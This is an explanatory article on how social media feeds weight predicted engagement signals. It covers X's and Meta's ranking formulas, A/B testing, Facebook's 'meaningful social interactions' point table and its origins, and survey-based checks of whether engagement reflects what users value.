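# Choosing the weights on engagement signals in social media feeds: experiments, revenue limits and the measurement of "meaningful social interaction"

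## How a feed scores posts and what the weights do

A social media feed is the list of posts a platform shows a user who opens its app or website. The simplest feeds show the newest posts first. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), most large platforms instead rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, though many started with a different order. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched in 2016, and Reddit in 2021. Engagement means the actions a platform records when someone sees a post, such as a like, a comment, a share, a tap on "hide" or the seconds spent looking, and each of these is an engagement signal.

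To rank posts by engagement, a platform uses machine-learning models to estimate how likely a user is to like, comment on, share or hide each post they might see. It multiplies each estimate by a number called the ranking weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. The weights therefore determine whether a post that will start an argument in the comments appears above one that people will like and scroll past. Setting them well is difficult because companies cannot tell from their logs whether people are better off for having used the feed. Instead, companies choose a measurable proxy, test different weights on random groups of users and check that revenue does not fall. The best-documented case is Facebook, which in 2018 began using a count of "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) to guide its feed ranking, and whose internal documents on the subject later became public.

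### One request, from candidates to final order

In *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), all managers at Facebook, used an invented user called Juan to describe how the process then worked. Since Juan had last logged in, one friend had posted a photo of a cocker spaniel and another a video of a morning run, a Page he followed had published an article about viewing the Milky Way, and his cooking group had added four sourdough recipes. These were candidate posts, and a real user had more than a thousand. Facebook also considered again any posts it had ranked for Juan earlier but he hadn't reached, and posts he had seen that had since started a conversation among his friends.

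A lightweight model cut the pool to about 500 posts. More powerful neural networks then predicted what Juan would do with each remaining post, and the system combined those predictions into one score per post and sorted the posts by score. A last pass broke up runs of similar content so that Juan did not get one video after another.

The details from 2021 are out of date, but the sequence of steps remains in use. *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that Facebook's owner, Meta, updated in June 2026, lists much the same steps and still gives the figure of about 500 posts. On Instagram, which Meta also owns, a lightweight model picks about 700 posts and the system scores about 500 of them, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. X gathers a few thousand candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some that a similarity search finds among strangers' posts. It keeps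 50 of these after scoring and shows 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026. X keeps the extra 15 because it runs some of its checks on whether it may show a post only after ranking.

The early cut limits what the weights can do, because a post that the light model drops never gets a full score. The limit is weaker at least on Explore, Instagram's page of suggested photos and videos, where Meta (2023) trained the light model to predict which posts the heavy model's ranking would put at the top. A change in the weights should therefore eventually affect the early cut too.

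### The value model

Engineers call the formula that turns predictions into a score a value model. Meta wrote out the one for Explore in that 2023 engineering post, and its general form is:

score = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

The index i runs over the actions that the platform predicts. The predicted action pᵢ is a model's estimate of the probability that this user will take action i on this post. The ranking weight on that action is wᵢ, and Σ means adding up the products wᵢpᵢ. Unwelcome actions lower a post's score. Meta's formula subtracts the term for "see less", and X gives negative weights to predicted blocks, mutes and reports.

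Suppose a user is quite likely to like post A but very unlikely to comment on it. The same user is less likely to like post B and more likely to comment on it.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Score, weights 1 and 5 | Score, weights 1 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With a weight of 1 on likes and 5 on comments, A scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25 and B scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20, so A ranks first. If the comment weight rises to 15, B leads by 0.50 to 0.35, even though the posts and the user's habits haven't changed. The two posts tie at a comment weight of 7.5, where both score 0.275.

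Only the ratio between the weights affects this order. Doubling the weights from 1 and 5 to 2 and 10 would double both scores and leave A on top. A pool of 500 posts contains nearly 125,000 pairs, and in many of them the two posts swap places at a particular ratio, which differs from pair to pair. A small change in one weight therefore swaps a few neighbouring posts, while a large change can reorder the whole feed.

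### Why data supplies the probabilities but not the weights

A platform can learn the probabilities from its logs, which hold an enormous number of records of whether a particular user who saw a particular post liked it. Engineers train a model on those records and can check its predictions against new ones. About one in five of the posts to which it gives a like probability of 0.20 should get a like. On Explore, Meta can retrain its models every hour as new records come in.

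A weight expresses what the platform wants more of. Logs record only what users did, so the platform can't determine from them alone that a comment is worth seven and a half likes.

Data can help once someone has chosen a target. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes how a team did this for Twitter's feed. The team thought it would be hard to directly specify an objective that balanced clicks, favourites, retweets and replies, so they started from one button, "See less often", and assumed that a user who presses it on a tweet does not value that tweet. A statistical model then estimated how strongly every other action indicated value. A retweet turned out to be better evidence than a reply, and a reply better evidence than a click. The model derived this ordering from data, but the team chose the button, and a different choice could have led to a different ordering.

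Other targets have the same structure. In 2021, Facebook surveyed people on whether a post had been worth their time and used the answers when combining predictions. Platforms also often want weights that keep users coming back over the long term. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes estimating these weights as a hard statistical problem with no agreed method. Estimates from ordinary usage records are precise but likely to be biased, because people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways the records miss. Experiments avoid this bias but have other difficulties.

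### Ranking weights are not points

People often confuse ranking weights with metric points. A ranking weight multiplies the predicted probability of a future action. A company assigns metric points to actions that have already happened and adds them up to see how its product is doing. Facebook's MSI is a metric of this kind.

Suppose a company's metric gives 1 point for a like and 5 for a comment, and 1,000 people similar to the user in the example see post A. If the predictions are accurate, about 200 of them like it and 10 comment. That makes 250 points, or 0.25 per viewer, which is the score A had under weights of 1 and 5. When the predictions are accurate and the weights equal the metric's points, a post's score is the number of points the company can expect from showing it once. This is why weights and points are so easy to confuse, and why a company can use one table for both. But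 it doesn't have to. Engineers can change a ranking weight because the model behind it is poor or a test went badly, and leave the metric as it was.

In August 2026, X released the weights on its signals, according to a TechCrunch story excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, presented them to marketers as points per action, with about 20 for a share by copied link, 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Other readers divided the size of the weight on reports (234) by the 0.5 for a like and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

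*A Like Is Worth 0.5* and a long comment in X's own code both rebut that arithmetic. The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny, rather than the number of reports. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it (the percentages are invented). The like term adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and the report term subtracts 0.0001 × 234 = 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel even though the like is 500 times more probable. Large weights are used partly so that rare actions can noticeably affect the score.

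Past actions also affect the ranking indirectly, through the predictions. In a longer account of Facebook's feed, Meta lists a post's total likes and comments among the inputs to its predictions. A thousand strangers' likes can raise the estimated chance that Juan will like the post too, but they don't add a fixed number of points to its score in his feed.

### How much of the simple sum survives in 2026

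X still uses a weighted sum to score posts. Its May 2026 release multiplied the predicted probability of each of fifteen actions, from a like to a report, by a weight and added the results. By August the model was making about sixty predictions, some of them quantities rather than probabilities. For example, each second that X expects a user to spend on a post adds 0.004 to the score, so 125 expected seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

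The weights are not always constants either. When two users follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post by one of them rises from 5 to 20. Once X has the sum, five adjustments follow:

- It squeezes the scores of posts whose negative terms outweigh their positive ones into a narrow band just above zero, below everything else.
- It may lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth place.
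- It cuts the score of an author's second post to 62.5%, of the third to 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.
- It multiplies posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
- It reorders the top of the list for variety.

Rules of this sort are normal. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the core of a full ranking system is typically linear, but the system often has hundreds of extra terms and context-dependent changes to weights.

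Meta publishes less about its scoring. In its longer account, it mentions more than 100 prediction models, whose outputs are combined into a "relevance score". The models predict, among other things, how likely the user is to comment, share, or find the post worth their time. A higher predicted chance that the user will hide the post, report it or react to it with anger moves the post down. Many of the predictions in the June 2026 description concern attention: whether the user will scroll past a post, skip a video, open a story to full screen, or follow a link out of Facebook and stay there. According to Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking*, one system ranks posts from friends, Pages and groups, another ranks suggested posts, and Meta then blends the two with advertisements.

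Neither description of the feed gives any weights or specifies that the predictions are combined in a sum. Meta writes that the influence of each prediction varies with the person and the post. The weights themselves could vary, but influence can also vary when the weights are fixed. Lada and colleagues pointed out that an action a person rarely takes drops out of the ranking automatically, because its predicted probability is close to zero whatever the weight. Given the Explore formula, Facebook's feed probably also has a weighted sum at its core, but this is an inference, whereas anyone can look up the formula X uses.

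The weights also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026, Mick, who reads each release of the code, tracked the weight on a predicted "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Mick also puts the weight on a like at 0.708, up from 0.5 in August. If both readings are right, the penalty shrank relative to a like, from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79, even though its own weight grew more negative.

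### Finding out what a change in weights does

Because so many rules apply after the sum, nobody can calculate in advance how a new weight will change people's behaviour. Platforms find out by running A/B tests, which assign users at random to versions of a product and compare their average outcomes. Each version is called an arm, and here each arm is one set of ranking weights.

Suppose a platform wants to compare comment weights of 5 and 15. It samples a million users and randomly assigns half to each weight. Heavy commenters, teenagers and people with slow phones then appear in both groups in nearly equal proportions, so a clear difference between the groups later must come from the weights. After a week, users with the weight of 5 have written an average of 2.00 comments each, and users with the weight of 15 have written 2.03. The difference, 0.03 comments per user, is the estimated treatment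 effect.

Some of that difference could still be due to chance. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect if the platform ran the same test many times with new random groups. It depends on how much users vary and how many are in the test. If the standard deviation of comments per person is 6 (most people write none, a few write dozens), the standard error is √(6²/500,000 + 6²/500,000), or 0.012. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.006 to 0.054. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in 95 tests out of 100. This one excludes zero, so the platform has fair grounds to believe that the heavier weight raised commenting, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Halving the standard error would require four times as many users.

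An objective metric is the outcome that a test is meant to raise, and a guardrail is an outcome that must not fall below a stated limit in the process. Meta's 2023 post calls these the "goal metric" and "regression thresholds", and engineers there specify both before an automated search for better settings begins. Guardrails need the same care with uncertainty as objectives do. If a rule allows revenue to drop by no more than 0.5%, and a test estimates a change of −0.2% with an interval from −0.7% to +0.3%, the estimate is within the limit but the interval includes drops that would breach it. The company has to decide whether its rule applies to the estimate or to the whole interval.

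The measured effect of a change to the feed can also depend on how long the test runs. Facebook once gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that their time on the site had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment stopped. A longer test would probably have found a larger drop.

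The choice of objective matters more than any of this. A test in which success means more comments will tend to favour a heavier weight on comments, whether the extra comments are congratulations or insults.

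## How Facebook built the meaningful social interactions metric

### What a platform could try to maximise

A company that runs a feed wants to sell advertising, keep people happy and bring them back. As Narayanan argued in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), nobody has a good way to measure how showing one person one post affects these aims in the long run, so the company needs a proxy that responds sooner. The main candidates are time spent, sessions, retention, survey ratings and weighted counts of interactions.

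Time spent is easy to record for every user, including those who never press a button, and the more time people spend, the more advertisements they can be shown. It was also a better target than clicks. Until 2012 YouTube favoured the videos people were most likely to click, and creators responded with misleading thumbnails. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, so a viewer who clicked and left at once added very little. But time also rises when people keep watching things they later wish they hadn't. Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed, told CNN in January 2018 that the company was "slightly overvaluing" time, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, report that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that increasing time spent had never been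 a goal, which is hard to reconcile with Mosseri's statement.

A session is one visit to the app. Counting sessions measures how often people choose to open the app, however long they stay. But a notification can also prompt a visit, whatever the person thinks of the feed. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

Retention, the share of people who still use the product months later, would reflect that kind of gradual disappointment, but it takes months to measure. A platform makes many changes in six months, and Narayanan notes that it can seldom run a test long enough to tell which of them drove people away.

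Surveys can measure things that logs don't record, such as whether someone was glad to have seen a post. Netflix once ranked films by the one-to-five rating it expected a viewer to give. But few people answer surveys. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their system on completed views rather than surveys or thumbs up because they had orders of magnitude more data on completed views. Goals based on surveys can also conflict with a company's other goals. In early 2021 Facebook used survey answers to train a model to recognise posts people considered "bad for the world". When the company ranked such posts lower in the feed, people opened the app less often, so it adopted a weaker version of the change.

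Weighted interactions are plentiful and arrive within minutes. Unlike the other candidates, they include comments, which usually involve another person. But someone has to decide how many likes a comment is worth, and people who learn the weight can deliberately generate comments.

Facebook never relied on a single measure. In an undated plan for a ranking experiment, its staff listed meaningful social interactions (MSI) and sessions together as "core growth metrics". The 2018 change gave weighted interactions a much larger role.

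### From falling comments to a new goal

Most of what outsiders know about the origin of MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. Reporters at several news organisations read them, including Hagey and Horwitz, who wrote about them in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

Charts in these documents show that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. Posts in which people write about their own lives, which staff called "original broadcast" posts, had been declining for years despite the company's efforts to stop the decline. Staff feared that people might eventually leave Facebook altogether. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams did conclude that video and other professional content had probably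 crowded out posts by ordinary people.

In November 2017 the News Feed team made meaningful interactions its goal and wanted a finished metric by the end of the year, which left little more than a month to choose the points. In a note dated 21 December, staff said the problem was how to use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment in that time, and they met the deadline. A spokeswoman later told Metz that Facebook ran three tests before launch, each applying the new scale at a different strength to a subset of users.

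Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018 in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018). It would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher in the feed. Mosseri's examples were a friend seeking advice, a friend asking for travel recommendations, and a news article or video that started a discussion. Because space in the feed is limited, users would see less from publishers and businesses, and Pages that drew few comments or reactions could lose the most reach. Mosseri wrote that live videos got six times as many interactions as regular ones. He also warned that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. The announcement gave no point values for interactions.

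### The public reason and the internal one

Zuckerberg justified the change on wellbeing grounds, citing research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with one another. He presented it as a sacrifice, saying he expected time on Facebook and "some measures of engagement" to go down. Three months later, in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, Mosseri (2018) still described the aim as more connection and less "consuming media in isolation".

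Facebook staff also discussed the falling numbers, which gave the company a financial reason to worry. For years it had warned investors that its revenue could suffer if users became less engaged. In a training video that Hagey and Horwitz describe, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then gave the business case: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

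When reporters raised falling interactions as a reason for the metric in 2021, Facebook repeated that it was meant to help users. A spokesperson told Merrill and Oremus (2021), for the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, that the goal was to "improve people's experience" by favouring conversations between family and friends. A spokeswoman told Metz that a "significant amount of internal and external research" had led to MSI, and that it was not a "sea change" because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. Facebook did not dispute in either answer that interactions had been falling. A few months before the documents came out, Bickert (2021) had told the US Senate on Facebook's behalf that its evaluation of product staff "does not turn on any single goal or metric". She wrote that engagement was one goal, alongside safety, security and the prevalence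 of objectionable content.

In tests from August 2018, time spent on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. However, according to a November 2019 research note that Metz cites, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018. The two findings may concern different measures or periods.

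Facebook's priorities are clearer from what it did when MSI conflicted with growth. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used the Android app each day. They proposed relying on MSI less and recommending more video, and by the end of September Facebook had a similar mix in 11 countries. More video would have been a strange remedy if wellbeing had been the overriding concern, since Zuckerberg had singled out video as something that did people little good. In early 2019 the ranking team was judging MSI as a means to more frequent visits, and concluded that optimising for it was no longer an effective way of "growing sessions".

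Such notes may not reflect company policy. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff explained that employees posted freely on the internal network and that outsiders easily misread what they wrote. However, Facebook did use the mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. Its managers most likely believed in both reasons, and the falling numbers probably explain why they were in such a hurry.

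### The point table

Reporters who worked from the documents agree on most of the metric points, but not all.

| Interaction | Metz | Hagey and Horwitz | Merrill and Oremus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | 5 | 5 in 2017, 4 in 2018, 1.5 in 2020 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | 5 | – |
| Very short comment, such as "yes" | – | – | 15 until 2020 |
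| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | 5 for a reply, 30 for an RSVP | – |
| "Significant" comment | 30 | 30 | up to 30 |
| "Significant" message or reshare | 30 | 30 | – |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video.

Some of the figures differ because they come from different dates. Metz took hers from a list labelled as final for the first half of 2018, so the cut in reactions from 5 to 4 probably came later that year. Facebook eventually reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Narayanan writes that a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like until 2020, when Facebook lowered the multiple to 1.5. His figure of 30 matches the weight for a reshare with text, while a plain reshare had a weight of 5. The disagreement over event replies is harder to explain, but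 the reporters may have used different versions of the table.

### Multipliers for closeness

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as the author of a post and someone commenting on it. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. None of these articles gives a figure for friends, so the calculations below assume that it was 1, which keeps a friend's comment at its full value.

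The same structure appeared in the ranking. From the documents and Facebook's public statements, Narayanan reconstructed the score of a post for a particular user as:

score = affinity × Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

Affinity here is the closeness between the user and the person who posted. The rest is the ordinary value model, with the metric's points used as ranking weights. Even without a separate affinity term, the predictions could reflect that a user comments more on friends' posts. Narayanan infers that Facebook added the term deliberately, to favour friends and family even where a stranger's post would draw more engagement in the short term.

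The company has since developed finer measures of closeness. Meta's *Friend bubbles* (2026) describes a feature that uses people's friends to draw their attention to short videos. One of the feature's models estimates closeness from surveys, and another learns from likes, comments and reshares after the feature appears.

### A quarrel and a photo

Suppose strangers argue under a post and leave 40 comments, all long enough to count as significant. A user's photo gets 40 likes and 5 significant comments from friends.

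| | Points before the multiplier | Multiplier | Final points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel between strangers | 40 × 30 = 1,200 | 0.3 | 360 |
| Friend's photo | 40 × 1 + 5 × 30 = 190 | 1 | 190 |

The multiplier for strangers cuts the quarrel's score from more than six times the photo's to nearly twice. Even with the multiplier, the quarrel would score higher than the photo with as few as 22 comments. The multiplier would have to drop to about 0.16 for the scores to be equal. If the strangers belonged to the same group, the quarrel would score 600.

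Assuming that all the comments are long also overstates the photo's score. People often write two or three words under a friend's picture but whole sentences in an argument. At 15 points for each short comment, the photo's total falls to 115, less than a third of the quarrel's. Emoji reactions count for more than likes, so if all 40 friends pressed "love" instead of "like" and the five comments were long, the photo would earn 350 points, almost as many as the quarrel.

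These totals are metric points, not ranking scores, so someone who never argues with strangers might still see the photo first. But a team trying to raise total MSI gains more from one such quarrel than from one such photo.

### How surveys and experiments set the points

A December 2017 memo, apparently the one Metz describes in detail, was titled "The story of deriving Meaningful Social Interactions metric weights" (Piccardi and Saveski, 2025, *Social Media Feed Ranking Algorithms*). Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about "what feedback they find meaningful to give and to receive". The answers let staff compare close friends with acquaintances, and comments with shares.

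Survey respondents found more meaning in whom they interacted with than in the type of interaction. Facebook used this result to adjust the multipliers and to check the points that its data scientists had worked out by other means. Yet the final numbers vary far more by type than by relationship. A long comment gets 30 times as many points as a like, but if friends' interactions counted in full, a friend's comment gets only a little over three times as many as a stranger's. The scale therefore probably didn't follow the survey closely.

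The weights did reflect another result. Many people put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. This fits the weight of only 5 points for a plain reshare, although adding five words raised it to 30.

To weigh likes, reactions and comments against each other, staff also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. They used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write, depending on the feedback their earlier posts received. The simplest way to turn such predictions into points is to compare the effects. For example, if 1,000 extra likes led people to write 2 more posts and 1,000 extra comments led to 60 more (these figures are invented), a comment would be worth 30 likes.

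On such a scale, feedback is "meaningful" if it gets people to post again. This overlaps with the ordinary sense of the word, since people who enjoy the replies to a post are more likely to write another. But Facebook had also been losing original posts for years, so the way it set the points partly reflected its own growth problem.

Some of the reasons behind the weights had little to do with surveys. Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so shows stronger feeling than a like. Merrill and Oremus also found that Facebook tended to put very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt, and emoji reactions were about a year old in 2017. The company told the news site Mashable at the time that reactions counted "a little more than likes", but they counted five times as much.

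Two outside researchers who commented for Metz thought Facebook had not done enough groundwork. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a nonprofit research group, noted that the memo did not mention asking people about the content of posts and comments. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst said that a change this large called for "thousands of different ways of testing it". He added that in some countries, such as Myanmar, people treated Facebook more as a news service than as a place to meet friends. A scale built around personal ties would suit users there poorly, even if Facebook had measured those ties well elsewhere.

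### What the count leaves out

The metric's most obvious omission is tone, since five words of condolence and a five-word insult both earn 30 points. Publishers and political parties soon complained that the new ranking rewarded hostility. The metric also ignores the tone of reactions, whose meaning varies between countries. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, but in December 2019 it still earned as much as a "love". Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to press "angry" to show dislike, although doing so would have led Facebook to show similar posts more often.

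The count also doesn't measure regret. Facebook counted deleted comments until autumn 2020, when it planned to filter them out, so a comment added to the total even if its author removed it within a minute. Comments that people left up added just as much when their authors regretted how they had spent the evening.

MSI gives no points for silent reading, although Facebook had known for years that it mattered. After asking users to rate their experience, Wang and Zhuo (2015), in *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos*, reported that people often chose not to like, comment on or share posts that were meaningful to them. Facebook responded by considering how long people spent on a story, the kind of signal that Mosseri wanted to rely on less in 2018. Under MSI, for example, a woman who reads every update about a friend's illness and then visits him contributes no points, while a stranger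 who writes a five-word comment on one of the updates contributes 9.

Finally, a conversation can affect people who take no part in it. Suppose a group of friends mock a classmate who has no Facebook account. They may all enjoy the exchange, and because they are friends, their comments keep their full value. The survey could not have revealed the problem because it asked people only about feedback they gave or received. According to a list of internal notes that Cameron and colleagues published, Facebook later planned to stop counting bullying, engagement bait and excessive commenting towards MSI. This would help the classmate only if Facebook could recognise the jokes as bullying.

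## Checking the metric against what users say they value

Facebook's survey about meaningful feedback couldn't show whether people were glad to have seen the posts that earned the most MSI points. A platform has to survey users about particular posts to find that out. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* records the conclusions of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already running such surveys.

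### From a question to a ranking signal

A platform first picks a small random share of the posts people view and asks about each one, for example "Was this video worth your time?" Picking at random avoids a weakness of engagement signals, which often come mostly from a small group of very active users. Some people also use the buttons tactically, for instance by reporting posts that oppose their cause.

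Engineers then train a model to predict the answers, which is in principle the same task as predicting likes but with far fewer examples. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes a recent model of this kind for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, which engineers reduce to yes or no. A small model learns to predict the answer, partly from the main ranking model's predictions of what the user will do. Because the main model has already learned from a vast number of actions, the small one can learn from just thousands of answers a day.

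The platform can now predict how a user would answer a survey question about a post, even if nobody was surveyed about that post, and give the prediction its own ranking weight. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted "worth your time" answers when it ranked political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. TikTok staff proposed in *USM* (2024) using survey predictions to limit bad experiences in particular, because users give much less negative feedback than positive.

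A platform can also use surveys purely to check other ranking changes, by asking the same question in both arms of an A/B test and comparing the answers. Facebook did this with a model that predicted dislike from light negative feedback, such as taps on the X in the corner of a post. When the ranking used that model, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%. A platform that ranks posts by predicted survey answers still needs to collect new answers, because the top-ranked posts will include many that the model has overrated.

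Facebook also checked MSI against users' answers, but it asked about the feed as a whole. In 2018 it compared users who had the new ranking with a holdout group kept on the old version. The new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. According to a 2019 internal document, even large samples showed little or no significant change in whether people were satisfied with News Feed, found it relevant or thought it showed them the people who mattered to them. Facebook had announced the change under the title "Bringing People Closer Together", and the last result gives little sign that it did so. But platforms find that few ranking changes shift answers to such broad questions enough to detect, which is one reason to ask about single posts.

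### Who answers, and what the answers mean

*A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that Spotify showed a survey to three million app users and just over 100,000, about 3%, responded. That is plenty to estimate an average, but the people who respond may differ from those who don't.

Suppose a feed has equal numbers of heavy and light users. Heavy users answer surveys 6% of the time and call 80% of posts worthwhile. Light users answer 2% of the time and call 40% worthwhile. The raw average is 70%, because three-quarters of the answers come from heavy users, but the true figure is 60%. A platform can correct this by counting each light user's answer three times as much. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, makes a correction of this kind using age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. Weighting can't fix differences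 that the platform doesn't record. If the light users who are most annoyed are also the least willing to answer, the corrected figure will still be too high.

Wording also has large effects. Staff at the workshop had often got significantly different answers when they asked whether a post angers the reader and whether it would anger others. Several said it was hard to get ratings below 4 on a five-point scale when asking whether something was worth someone's time, because that is a low standard. YouTube therefore offered mostly favourable options, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that people could distinguish the fine from the excellent.

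A company can also word a survey question to get the result it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company can then use an innocuous question to justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote. That may be a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but the survey is no longer an independent test of what users value.

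Even a good question gives noisy data. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Such predictions are poor guesses about one person's answer on one post, but they can still be useful for ranking. If the relationship is linear, posts whose predictions are one standard deviation above average will get answers that average 0.2 standard deviations better, and a feed chooses between posts thousands of times. Several platforms also found that one model could work well for some topics and badly for others, such as cats and politics, so they might need to collect extra answers on the topics where it did badly.

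### How more engagement can mean less value

Engagement metrics need to be checked against what users say they value because people can use a feed more without getting more out of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model in which this happens even though the platform aims to make its users happy.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. While it is interested, each post gives it an average value of v but takes up time the user could spend on something else worth W. After each post, it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. With probability p it wants another, and the user carries on whether or not the reflective self has had enough. The paper calls p "moreishness", the quality that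 makes people want to keep eating potato chips.

A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts. After that, impulse keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, which bring no value and still cost W each:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the second line is negative, the user doesn't open the app. The table starts from a feed with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and changes one thing at a time.

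| Feed | p | q | Posts viewed | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish posts | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Still more moreish | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| Beyond the limit | above 0.71 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test that counted posts viewed would show the same increase for the second and third feeds, from 5 to 6, even though one made the visit more valuable and the other made it 40% less valuable. A survey could detect the difference, because about one in six posts in the third feed comes after the user has stopped caring.

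If the platform kept making its posts harder to stop scrolling through, it would see engagement rise steadily until the user quit without warning. Visits would be longest just before that point, when a visit is worth nothing to the user. This resembles the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes the app.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that when moreish posts are also more enjoyable, value to users in their model can rise with engagement for a while before it falls. The model assumes that users correctly judge what an average visit is worth to them. People who overestimate it would keep coming back even though their visits left them worse off, so the platform would not be warned by seeing them leave.

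### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this gap between use and value exists on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person while it collected them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

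Because both sets of tweets came from the same person at the same moment, differences between them reflect the effect of the ranking beyond that of the person's choice of accounts. Milli and colleagues measured these differences in standard deviations of the chronological tweets. If an outcome has a bell-shaped distribution, an increase of 0.47 standard deviations would move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile.

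| Outcome, ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
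| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The ranked tweets also made people slightly happier (+0.12), as the researchers had expected. They had not expected the tweets to make people sadder and more anxious as well.

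Participants thus liked the ranked tweets a little more overall but the political ones less. In its own experiment, Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016. They saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Ranking greatly increased use, even though it was hardly better than no ranking at giving people what they said they wanted.

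The audit has limits. The participants came from an online site for paid tasks and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Each judged about twenty tweets in a row, which is tiring and unlike scrolling. The ranking also influences the chronological feed, since people find many of the accounts they follow through ranked tweets. But the results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the anger and hostility in the tweets.

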